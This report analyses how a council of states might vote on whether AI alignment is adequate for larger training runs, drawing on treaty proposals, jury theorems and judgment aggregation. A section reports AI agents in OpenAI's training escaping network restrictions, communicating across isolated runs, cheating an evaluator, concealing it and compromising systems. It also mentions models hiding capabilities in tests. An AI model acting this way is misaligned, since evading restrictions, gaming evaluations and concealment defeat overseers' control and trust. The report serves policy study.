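# How states could vote on whether AI alignment is adequate: honest assessment and national interest

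## What states would be voting on, and two ways to understand the vote

In an adequacy vote, states would decide whether AI alignment is good enough to permit training a more powerful AI system. An aligned system pursues the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Developers train a system by running a very large number of arithmetic operations over data, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable systems. Governments can estimate the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP) before it starts, so they can set a limit. If someone wanted to exceed that limit, a body of states would vote on whether to allow the larger run.

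Two worries motivate having states decide together whether alignment is adequate. A badly aligned system that outperforms people at everything could harm every country, whichever one built it. And a state that stops development alone may only let a rival take the lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guessed that after an American pause, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

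No body of states has the power to approve or forbid AI training today, so the decision rules that follow are all proposals. The US and China, the two leading AI powers, have gone no further than talks. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue between them on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, similarly reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two sides would "exchange views". In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of the dialogue as already established, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of the three reports mentions any authority over training runs.

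### Who would decide, and by what rule

The most restrictive design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted there bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility approve them in writing, and either side can refuse.

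Those approvals concern small systems. The actual vote on adequacy would be a decision to raise the ceiling, made by an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so any member can block a change. A technical body can propose new limits, and its director can impose urgent ones for thirty days, but each council member can veto them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, any fundamental change needs an amendment, which also requires the council's consensus. Other countries can join the treaty, and the council can invite some of them into its debates, but they have no vote unless the council makes them members. Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that its methods work, but they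 leave the details open.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, sketches a very different rule. Mostly democratic countries would jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project is modeled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium of the 1960s, and votes would follow investment, as they do in a company. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and eight other founding members 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training frontier models on their own, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself, and major decisions would need two thirds.

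Much then depends on whether a larger training run counts as a major decision. The draft treaty text in the note's appendix lists major decisions, including the choice of company to do the work, constraints on the values the AI is trained to follow, the moment of deployment, the release of model weights, and amendments to the treaty. The list includes neither scaling up nor any single training run, though it may not be exhaustive. As a partial safeguard, the project must follow a responsible scaling policy, which ties each step up in scale to safety measures and takes two thirds of the votes to adopt. The states would therefore set the conditions together, but the United States could decide alone whether a particular run meets them, unless the policy provided otherwise.

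The note's main text and appendix give different versions of the two-thirds rule. The main text also requires agreement from two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, so any four of them could block a major decision. The appendix omits that condition. Without it, the eight founding members other than the United States could not block a decision by themselves, because their combined 15% is well short of a third. And if companies bought the whole 23% on sale, and votes were divided only among the equity that carries them, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds.

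Two other proposals give experts the role that these give governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine every model above a compute limit at intervals during its development. The institutes "should be convinced" that the model poses no unacceptable risk, and if they determine that it does, the states must ensure that development pauses. The recommendations contain no rule for cases that fall between these two conditions. If the American institute were satisfied but the Chinese institute had doubts it could not prove, the institutes as a group would not be convinced, but they would not have determined that the risk is unacceptable either. Such a case is easy to imagine, because an institute may get deep access only to models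 developed in its own country and would have to trust the other institutes' results for the rest.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a voting rule for a single country. In her scenario, the US government runs a single national AGI project, and Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts authority to approve or reject the training of a large model at a new compute threshold. The project's technical teams bring the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The board must approve it by a supermajority before training begins and again at later checkpoints. She doesn't specify the size of the supermajority. Foreign states have no say, but a council of states could copy the proposal, which is the clearest attempt to confine such a vote to the technical question.

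The remaining design builds the vote into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe AI chips with an attached security processor that enforces rules about what the chip may compute. States would vote on updates to the rules, and a chip would accept an update only if it carried enough of their cryptographic signatures. In the basic version, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign. The alternative is a "k of n" rule, under which an update needs k of the n total votes. A state can block an update alone only if it holds more than n − k votes (Aarne and Petrie write "at least", but a state with exactly n − k votes would leave the others with the k they need). They expect any major state to insist on having enough votes to block an update alone, because otherwise the rest could pass a rule that slows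 down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or could press a leading country to share its technology.

The effect of a voting rule depends on what happens when the states fail to agree, as well as on the size of the majority required. Both MIRI's council and the basic hardware scheme require unanimity, but with opposite effects. On MIRI's council the states vote to relax a ban, so the most cautious member can stop a training run. In the hardware scheme they vote to add restrictions, so any state can keep a training run legal, and Aarne and Petrie observe that the most risk-tolerant signatory then sets the level of risk for everyone. Their scheme limits this somewhat by giving each set of rules an expiry date, perhaps three months away. If the states can't agree on new rules or on extending the old ones, the chips lock down or fall back to a restrictive baseline.

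### Judgments about a fact, or a contest of interests

All these designs count votes, but what the votes are supposed to express is another matter, and political theory offers two old answers.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that citizens voting on a law give their opinion on whether it accords with the general will, roughly the common good, rather than on whether they like it. A citizen in the minority should therefore conclude that he was mistaken. The Marquis de Condorcet supplied mathematics that fits this view in his *Essai* of 1785 on majority decisions. He showed that if each voter is right more often than wrong, and voters err independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. The philosopher Joshua Cohen's "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy" (1986) sets out three commitments of such a view: there is a standard of correctness that does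 not depend on the outcome of the vote, votes express beliefs about what meets that standard rather than preferences, and voters treat one another's beliefs as evidence and adjust their own accordingly.

A voting rule is truth-tracking if it tends to give the answer that matches the fact. In an adequacy vote, the fact is whether the system is safe. This is an easier case for Cohen's view than the one Rousseau had in mind. People can reasonably doubt that there is a general will for an assembly to discover, but it is harder to doubt that a trained system will either stay within its developers' intentions or go outside them, however a council votes.

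The rival tradition starts from what voters want. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated collective decisions as exchanges among people with different interests, an account that doesn't require a correct answer for voters to find. They asked which majority a self-interested person would choose before knowing how future votes would divide people. A smaller majority makes it easier for others to impose decisions that harm him, while a larger one makes agreement slower and harder because each voter can hold out for better terms. The best rule minimises the total burden from both. Vote trading is respectable in this account because it lets a voter who cares a little about one issue help someone who cares a lot, in return for help later.

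William Riker went further in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), one of the books Cohen was answering. When there are three or more options, sensible counting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences, so Riker concluded that a result cannot be read as the will of the voters. He argued that this problem affects yes-or-no ballots too, because somebody first had to cut the options down to two. For example, a council that votes on a training run ten times larger than the last doesn't learn how many members would have preferred one three times larger. Riker's argument is about adding up preferences, so it is a much weaker objection to a vote that pools evidence about a fact, but states may vote their preferences even when the question is factual.

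This report uses "interest bargaining" to mean that a state uses its vote to get the outcome, or the payment, that best serves its own country. The proposals give reason to expect this. Scher and colleagues say that decision-making power in their treaty reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". Forethought defends the 52% American share as feasible because it reflects American dominance in AI. These reasons are about power, though they may be good ones, since a treaty that the strongest states reject will protect nobody. Someone who wanted only the most accurate answer would weight the votes by how well each state can judge a system, and would count investment only to the extent that it came with expertise.

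Hastings-Woodhouse tries hardest to keep honest assessment and national interest apart. She wants the board's authority limited, as far as possible, to technical safety, with strategy left to others. She also draws on a 1983 report by the US National Research Council that separated risk assessment, which describes how large a risk is, from risk management, which weighs it against other things and so involves value judgments. Her project would have a team whose only job is assessment. Yet she concedes in a footnote that the line is not sharp, and that worry about falling behind an adversary could unintentionally affect the board's tolerance for risk. If that can happen to appointed experts inside one government, it can surely happen to delegates who take instructions from rival governments. An actual vote on adequacy would probably mix honest assessment with national interest, and the practical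 question is how much of each it would contain.

### One result in a nine-state council

In an invented example that illustrates the difference, a council of nine states with one vote each decides whether a larger training run may go ahead. Forethought's project also has nine founding members, but their votes are weighted. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the proposed system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each state then examines it, through its own safety institute or whatever expertise it can find, and gets private evidence, called a signal, which is simplified here to "looks safe" or "looks unsafe".

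A state's competence is the probability that its signal matches the fact. In the nine-state council, every state has a competence of 0.7, so each has a 70% chance of seeing "looks safe" if the system is safe and a 70% chance of seeing "looks unsafe" if it is unsafe. For now, the states err independently, so one state's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. On average, a safe system will look safe to 6.3 of the nine states, and an unsafe one will look safe to 2.7. None of these numbers is based on measurement. A competence of 0.7 is clearly better than a coin toss but far from certain, and it keeps the arithmetic simple.

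An honest vote, which researchers call informative voting, follows the state's signal, with a yes after "looks safe" and a no after "looks unsafe". The council can err by permitting unsafe training (a false approval) or by forbidding safe training (a false refusal).

Now suppose the required majority is five, and the council votes five to four in favour.

If all nine votes were honest, a 5–4 vote for approval is weak evidence that the system is safe. Four of the yes votes cancel the four no votes, so the result is only as informative as a single state's signal. Someone who began at even odds should now put the chance that the system is safe at 70%, which means the run would go ahead with a 30% chance of a false approval. The closeness of the vote is a warning, since it shows that the evidence is divided. A state on the losing side should also be less sure of its own signal than it was before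 the vote.

If the votes came out of interest bargaining, the same five to four result might mean that five governments expect orders for their chip makers or early access to the new system, and four expect to fall further behind. The result then carries no information about safety, and the odds stay at their initial 50%. The narrow margin is not a warning either. Riker argued in an earlier book, *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), that when there is a fixed prize to divide, a winning side has reason to grow no larger than it must, because every extra member takes a share. A majority of five out of nine is therefore the size one would expect. Losing gives the other four governments no reason to doubt their evidence, though they have some reason to ask what it would take to be included next time.

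The two readings differ most when a state trades its vote. Suppose one of the four opponents switches in return for a promise of advanced chips, so the result becomes six to three. Buchanan and Tullock would see an ordinary exchange that possibly leaves both parties better off. An observer who still took every vote as honest would see the yes margin grow from one vote to three, and would raise the probability that the system is safe from 70% to about 93%, even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

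The ballots look the same whether states are giving honest judgments or bargaining over their interests, but the council would need different rules for each. If it wants honest judgments, it should have members record their evidence before they negotiate and keep payments separate from the vote. If it wants a bargain that states will stick to, it should let them talk early and pay each other freely.

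## Writing a question that has a right answer

A vote can track the truth only if the question has a true answer that doesn't depend on how the votes fall. Some questions have no such answer. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, accept that in some settings the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. But they point out that a losing minority can grant that the majority had every right to decide and still believe that it decided wrongly, judged by the group's own goals. "Is alignment adequate?" mixes a question that has an independent answer with one that may not, so a council that votes on it as worded can't tell which one its members answered.

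### An estimate and a risk limit

Suppose two delegates study the same system and agree that there is a 2% chance of losing control of it within a year. One votes no because her government accepts at most a 1% chance, and the other votes yes because his would accept 5%, so their votes cancel out. Two other delegates might both vote yes even though one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 4%. Judging whether alignment is "adequate" combines an estimate of how likely loss of control is with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Only the estimate has a right answer, and governments may have good reasons to set different limits, since they stand to gain and lose different things.

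Treaty drafters have often not separated the two. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that would forbid development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until "adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Neither "unacceptable" nor "adequate" is given a numerical threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closer to a usable question. In her proposal, the project would define in advance the risk thresholds at which development must halt, and an assessment team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

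A council could get from "Is alignment adequate?" to a question with a right answer in five steps.

1. *Name the outcome.* The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), offers a starting point. This panel, which the UN General Assembly created to inform governments, counts control as lost once people can no longer "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. "Reliably" leaves room for argument, so the ballot needs an event that an inspector could recognise.
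2. *Name the system.* A compute ceiling isn't enough, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. The ballot should refer to a particular developer's training plan.
3. *Name the use and the period.* A model that a hundred researchers use on an isolated network poses a different risk from one that the public can use. And without an end date, nobody could ever say that the event had failed to happen.
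4. *Make the question conditional.* The system doesn't exist yet, and the vote helps decide whether it ever will. If the question begins "if the developer carries out this plan", its answer no longer depends on how the council votes.
5. *Fix the risk limit beforehand.* States agree on the highest acceptable probability before anyone proposes a particular system, and the ballot then asks only for an estimate.

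The result might read:

> If the developer trains the system in this plan, with at most 10^27 FLOP, and uses it only for internal research under the safeguards listed, what is the probability that within twelve months of the start of training it will operate on computers it has no permission to use, or keep running for more than an hour after an order to stop?

The limit in this invented case might be 1%. Choosing it is a political decision, and governments can reasonably bargain over it. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, the bargain should also be easier early on, because no government yet knows whether a strict limit will hold back its own companies or its rival's.

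The council must still turn nine estimates into one decision. It could use the median, which is below 1% exactly when at least five states put the risk below 1%. This rule is too pessimistic when states hold separate evidence, because several modest reasons for confidence can add up to a strong reason. In the nine-state council, a state that sees "looks safe" should put the chance that the system is unsafe at 30%, so the median can never fall below 30%. Yet if eight of the nine honestly report "looks safe", the combined evidence puts the chance at about 0.3%.

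A published limit doesn't stop governments from voting in their national interest either. A government that wants the run to go ahead can give an estimate below the limit, such as 0.9%, whatever it believes. But it then has to defend that estimate for the event described in the question, and it can no longer justify its vote by saying it tolerates more risk than its neighbours.

### What the states would judge

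Test results alone can't supply the estimate. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI safety institute has said evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe. Small changes to the wording of a test can change the score significantly, and nobody can list in advance every way a system might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss Righetti's point that a model that can't do something dangerous in a test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous in practice. But inferring safety from a failed test depends on the model performing as well as it can, which is hard to take for granted in a system that might have reasons to hide what it can do.

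For this reason some proposals put the burden on developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", usually in the form of a safety case. The developer states a claim, such as that the probability on the ballot is below 1%, breaks it down into conditions that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each condition. States can then judge whether the evidence supports the conditions and whether the conditions are enough to establish the claim.

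How well delegates can judge it depends on what they can see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one developer's written argument on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future. A delegate with the same access could check whether a conclusion follows from the reported evidence, but would have to trust the developer about the evidence itself. The council should therefore set the terms of access and not let the developer decide which findings council members may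 publish.

### When every condition passes and the conclusion fails

Suppose three states study a safety case that rests on three conditions, and the system is capable enough that all three conditions must hold for it to be safe. The tests must be valid, meaning that behaviour in testing predicts behaviour in use. The mitigations, which are the system's training and restricted access, must keep it within bounds. The monitoring must let operators notice an escape attempt in time to stop it.

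| | Tests are valid | Mitigations work | Monitoring works | System is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| State B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| State C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one. A council that votes on the conditions and draws the logical conclusion would therefore approve the run, even though all three states believe the system is unsafe and would unanimously refuse if they voted directly on safety. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it can arise even when every state reasons well.

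List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure for deciding such linked questions can do five desirable things at once: work for any combination of consistent individual views, count every member equally, apply the same rule to every question, settle every question, and always give consistent answers. A council has to give up one of them. If it votes only on the conclusion, it avoids the dilemma but leaves the conditions undecided. If it votes only on the conditions and derives its answer about safety from them, it no longer applies the same rule to every question.

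Which vote is more accurate depends on what the states are good at judging. Suppose each of the nine states has a competence of 0.7 on each condition, rather than on the system as a whole, and all their errors are independent. If all three conditions hold, a state will recognise all three only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so most states will usually vote against a safe system. The table gives the chance that the council approves.

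| Rule in the nine-state council | All three conditions hold | Exactly one condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes on the conclusion | 16% | 0.5% |
| Five votes on each condition | 73% | 8% |
| Six votes on each condition | 39% | 1.3% |
| Eight votes on each condition | 0.8% | below 0.01% |

Suppose each of the three conditions is equally likely to hold, and the prior probability that all three hold is 50%. Requiring five votes on each condition then gives the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 58% for requiring five votes on the conclusion. But it also produces sixteen times as many false approvals when one condition fails. Requiring six votes on each condition looks like a better compromise. Approval under that rule is nearly as strong evidence of safety as approval in a direct vote, and the council would permit more than twice as many safe systems as under a direct vote.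 Requiring eight votes on each condition guarantees that at least six states accept the whole safety case, since at most three can have rejected any part of it. At this level of competence, however, that rule amounts to a ban.

Bovens and Rabinowicz found that when a conclusion depends on two conditions, voting on the conditions is usually more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Voting on the conclusion does better when there are few voters, they are not very competent, and the conclusion is probably false. In those circumstances, voters often correctly reject the conclusion for a mistaken reason, such as thinking the wrong condition is unmet.

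Voting on each condition separately can also do worse than voting on the overall question. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List imagines the board of a space agency judging whether a shuttle is free of serious risk. Each expert is good at sensing that something is wrong, but poor at finding the faulty component. Suppose a council of nine states is judging an AI system whose monitoring is broken, and seven of them notice a problem. Two blame the tests, two the mitigations and three the monitoring. The conditions pass by 7–2, 7–2 and 6–3, so a vote on conditions would approve a system that seven states correctly think is unsafe. List advises finding out which questions the voters can answer better than chance, and voting on those.

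Many safety cases rely instead on defence in depth, where the system stays under control as long as at least one of several layers works. Suppose there are three layers, and each of three states trusts only one, a different one in each case. All three states will agree that the system is safe, even though two of the three reject any given layer. Voting on the layers is then more cautious than voting on the conclusion. A council that wants to be cautious could therefore choose the more permissive procedure if it decides before reading the safety case.

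### Which ballot is easier to manipulate

States may not report their judgments honestly. In the three-state example, State A accepts the tests and the mitigations but thinks the monitoring will fail. If the council votes on conditions, A can see that the run will be approved and can block it by falsely voting against the tests too. States B and C could do the same. List and Franz Dietrich proved that if every voter cares mainly about the final outcome, each has an incentive to accept all the conditions or reject them all, and the two procedures then always give the same decision. Voting on conditions is then no more accurate, and it leaves the council with a misleading record of what its members think is wrong.

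When states vote directly on the conclusion, a state that wants the council to agree with its own verdict does best to report that verdict. This guarantee doesn't cover a state that would rather the council be right than agree with it, since such a state may have reason to take account of what the others know. It also doesn't restrain a partisan state, which wants the same outcome whatever the facts are.

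A direct vote also lets voters hide their reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz ask whether voting on each condition separately might get the right answer more often when voters can't be trusted to apply the agreed criteria and bring in private concerns. That worry applies well to states. A government that wants chip orders can vote "safe" without explanation, but if it has to say publicly that a monitoring system works, its own engineers may contradict it. List mentions the risk of exposure as one reason people may be more honest when they argue in public, though he considers it an open question how far this can be relied on.

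The best compromise is probably to base the outcome only on the estimate for the whole system, but have each state also publish its findings on the conditions. A state then gains little directly by misreporting a condition, and other experts can still challenge its reasons.

Asking for probabilities also helps with the dilemma. Suppose each state in the three-state example gives 90% to each condition it accepts and 20% to the one it doubts, and treats the conditions as independent. The average for each condition is 67%, but every state calculates a 16% chance that all three hold, so the average is also 16%. These figures are consistent. The yes-or-no votes led to a contradiction because they discarded the doubts that accumulate across the conditions. The council should still ask for the overall probability directly, because multiplying the three averages would give 30%, nearly twice what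 any state believes.

### What the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident settles

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines an incident that is the kind of evidence a council would have to interpret. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No human directed the individual steps.

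After this incident, a state can no longer argue that such behaviour appears only in artificial laboratory set-ups, and the safeguards around those agents clearly failed. The incident would count as a yes on the invented ballot above, because the agents operated on computers they had no permission to use. The answer is less clear under the panel's own definition, because people did stop the activity and the panel treats the episode as a warning of one possible route to loss of control.

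The incident also bears on all three conditions of the safety case. Cheating an evaluator undermines the tests, getting around network restrictions defeats a mitigation, and concealment undermines monitoring. A system that hides its behaviour could therefore mislead a state about all three conditions, so the state's errors can't be assumed independent. Suppose none of the conditions holds, and the nine-state council needs five votes on each to approve the system. If errors are independent, the council would give a false approval about 0.1% of the time. If a state that is wrong about one condition is always wrong about the other two, the figure is 10%.

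The brief doesn't answer the ballot's question. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it warns that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It also makes no recommendations, leaving governments to decide how much risk is acceptable. A scientific body is right to leave them that decision, but they also have to estimate the risk themselves.

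Even the cause of the agents' behavior is disputed. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what their developer had built them to do. In their view, a system takes harmful shortcuts when it is given a fixed goal, the legitimate ways of reaching that goal are removed and few rules are enforced. They would address this through corporate liability. The panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

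A ballot on whether alignment is adequate would force states to take sides in this argument. Someone who agreed with Tucker and colleagues might answer that alignment was never the problem, while still expecting the same company to have another break-in. The rewritten question avoids this because the event counts whatever its cause, so a careless developer raises the probability just as a misaligned system does.

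### Whether there is a fact to track

Loss of control is a vague idea, with many cases between a system that ignores one instruction and a system that nobody can switch off, so a sceptic could still call the question's precision false. The usual reply is to stipulate a cutoff, as the ballot does by setting a limit of one hour after an order to stop. Some borderline cases will remain, but most outcomes will fall clearly on one side. The bigger problem is that an event inspectors can check easily may not be the one that matters most. A system that quietly manipulated its operators, for example, might never receive an order to stop. The council can list more events, though each addition makes the answer harder to estimate.

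An estimate such as "2%" can answer a factual question, even though a particular system will either escape within twelve months or it won't. The fact is whether the system would escape under the plan, and the percentage expresses how strongly the evidence points to it. After many votes, the council could score states' estimates against events, but only for the runs it approved. If it refuses a run, nobody finds out whether the system would have escaped. Similarly, engineers who close a bridge before it collapses don't find out how much weight it could bear, but few people conclude that there was no fact about it.

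The evidence may be too thin to answer the question reliably. Tucker and colleagues quote the panel's brief as saying that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood of outcomes such as human extinction. That is a serious problem for the accuracy of the votes and may justify a very low risk limit, but the question still has a right answer even if nobody knows it. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The panel warns in its *Preliminary Report* that clear evidence may come too late to use. A narrow question about one system over one year should also be easier to answer than one about the fate of humanity.

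The hardest objection is that values enter the estimate itself. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must first decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A state that declares a monitoring system "valid" makes this kind of decision. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let others decide what to do. A ballot that asks for an estimate is based on this reasoning.

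Rudner anticipated that answer. He would say that reporting 2% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which requires the same kind of judgment. He is right that the judgment remains, but it has much less influence on the report, especially if states report ranges. A delegate who writes "2%, and possibly anything from 0.5% to 6%" leaves the question of how much risk to accept almost entirely to the people who set the limit.

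## How far to trust a count of honest votes

If all nine states in the invented council vote honestly on the system as a whole, a simple majority is right about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for any single member.

### Why a majority beats its members

That figure comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters are honest, that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that they err independently. Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, also list the conditions that the question has exactly two possible answers and that both are equally likely beforehand. If all this holds and the group decides by simple majority, a larger group is right more often than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

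For a group of a given size, the chance is a sum of binomial terms. Any particular set of five states is right, with the other four wrong, with probability 0.7^5 × 0.3^4. There are 126 ways to pick the five, so exactly five states are right 17% of the time. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives 90%. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the general formula for n voters with competence p:

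> P(majority is right) = the sum, from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n, of [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

By the law of large numbers, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, so in a very large group the share of correct votes settles near p, each voter's chance of being right, which is more than half.

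Adding two voters to an odd-sized group changes the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers join the losing side. This corrects a wrong decision if both are right and overturns a right one if both are wrong. Taking into account how likely each kind of split is, a correction is p/(1 − p) times as likely as a new error, where p is each voter's chance of being right. In the nine-state council, that ratio is 7/3. Each added pair therefore makes the group more accurate, but by less than the pair before. One state is right 70% of the time, three 78%, five 84%, seven 87%, nine 90% and eleven 92%.

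The states' competence matters more than how many of them vote. If each of the nine states had a 80% chance of judging correctly, the majority would be right 98% of the time. With a 70% chance each, twenty-five states would be needed to do as well. With a 55% chance each, the majority of the nine would be right only 62% of the time.

### How many votes to require

An overall accuracy of 90% hides two different mistakes, and the required majority trades one for the other.

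| Yes votes required | False approval, if the system is unsafe | False refusal, if the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Six | 2.5% | 27% |
| Seven | 0.4% | 54% |
| Eight | 0.04% | 80% |
| Nine | 0.002% | 96% |

A council that required unanimity would almost never approve an unsafe system, but it would reject 24 of every 25 safe ones. The best voting rule depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to reject a safe one.

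Call that the cost ratio. Approval risks a loss if the system is unsafe, and refusal risks one if it is safe, so the council should approve when the odds that the system is safe exceed the cost ratio. Bayes' rule supplies the odds. A "looks safe" signal is 7/3 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, so each honest yes vote multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each no vote divides them by the same amount:

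> odds that the system is safe = prior odds × (7/3)^(yes votes − no votes)

With even prior odds, five yes votes out of nine give odds of 2.3 to 1 that alignment is adequate, six give 12.7, seven give 69, eight give 377 and nine give about 2,050. If a false approval is 9 times as bad as a false refusal, the council should require six votes. If it is 100 times as bad, the council should require eight. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) derives simple majority as the best rule when the two mistakes are equally bad and the prior odds are even.

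Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved the general version, which also allows for uneven prior odds. If most proposed systems of some kind are dangerous, the council might start at a 10% chance that a given one is safe. If wrongly approving a system is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the votes alone must supply odds of 81 to 1 in favor of safety, so the requirement rises from six votes to eight.

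Setting a risk limit amounts to deciding how many times as bad a false approval is as a false refusal. The 1% limit on the invented ballot sets that ratio at 99, so the council would approve only at odds of 99 to 1 or better, which takes eight yes votes. It would then refuse 80% of safe systems, and its expected losses would be only about 15% lower than under a permanent ban. At a ratio of 9, voting halves the losses. If the ratio were above about 2,050, even nine yes votes would not justify approval. Nitzan and Paroush's theorem covers this case too. When the prior odds and the relative harm of the two errors outweigh anything the advisers could report, the decision-maker should decide without asking them.

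The same arithmetic applies to MIRI's proposed council, which would have two members, each with a veto. If both had a competence of 0.7, the council would approve 9% of unsafe systems, about as many as nine states under simple majority, and refuse 51% of safe ones. Two yes votes would still leave a 16% chance that the system was unsafe, because two votes, even unanimous ones, don't supply much evidence. To reduce that chance to 1%, each member would need a competence of about 0.91.

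The odds depend on the lead of yes votes over no votes, whatever the size of the council. At a cost ratio of 100, councils of nine and 99 states both need a lead of seven, which means eight votes to one in the smaller council and 53 to 46 in the larger. Laslier and Weibull (2006) proved that the cost ratio eventually stops affecting the best required share of the vote as a body grows. A treaty that fixes a fraction, such as two thirds, therefore becomes stricter as members join, provided the newcomers bring independent evidence.

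Laslier and Weibull also allow for voters who recognise one fact more reliably than the other, which matters if unsafe systems are harder to identify. Suppose each state recognises a safe system 90% of the time but an unsafe one only 55% of the time. A yes vote then doubles the odds of safety, while a no vote divides them by 5.5. Simple majority would approve 38% of unsafe systems. If approving an unsafe system is nine times as bad as refusing a safe one, the best rule is to require eight yes votes, which cuts false approvals to 0.9% but refuses 23% of safe systems.

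### States that know more than others

Real states would not all have a competence of 0.7, since some have institutes full of engineers and others would be reading summaries. Nitzan and Paroush showed that the best rule in this case weights each voter by the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, ln(p/(1 − p)). A state at 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, a state at 0.7 gets 0.85 and a state at 0.6 gets 0.41. One state at 0.9 therefore outweighs five opposing states at 0.6, but not six.

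Weak voters can still improve a group's decision if votes are weighted. Shapley and Grofman consider five people, two who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the best two deciding alone, but a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The weighted vote follows the best two when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't.

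Sometimes one voter should decide alone. If the prior odds are even and the two kinds of error are equally bad, Nitzan and Paroush's condition for this is that the best voter's weight exceeds everyone else's combined. A council meets this condition if one state is right 90% of the time and the other eight are each right 55% of the time. A simple majority of all nine would be right only 71% of the time, compared with 90% for the single state.

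That result would be hard to act on. The state most competent to judge a system is probably the one where its developer is based, since its institute is likely to have the best access, but that state's companies are also likely to gain most from approval. The weight should reflect how much the council can learn from the state's vote, which may be much less than the state's scientists know. Suppose a state with a competence of 0.9 votes yes half the time regardless of its evidence, and votes honestly the rest of the time. Its yes vote multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.7, little more than that of an honest state with a competence of 0.6, while its no vote still divides them by 9. A council that suspects a state of favouring approval therefore has good reason to discount its yes votes but give its no votes full weight.

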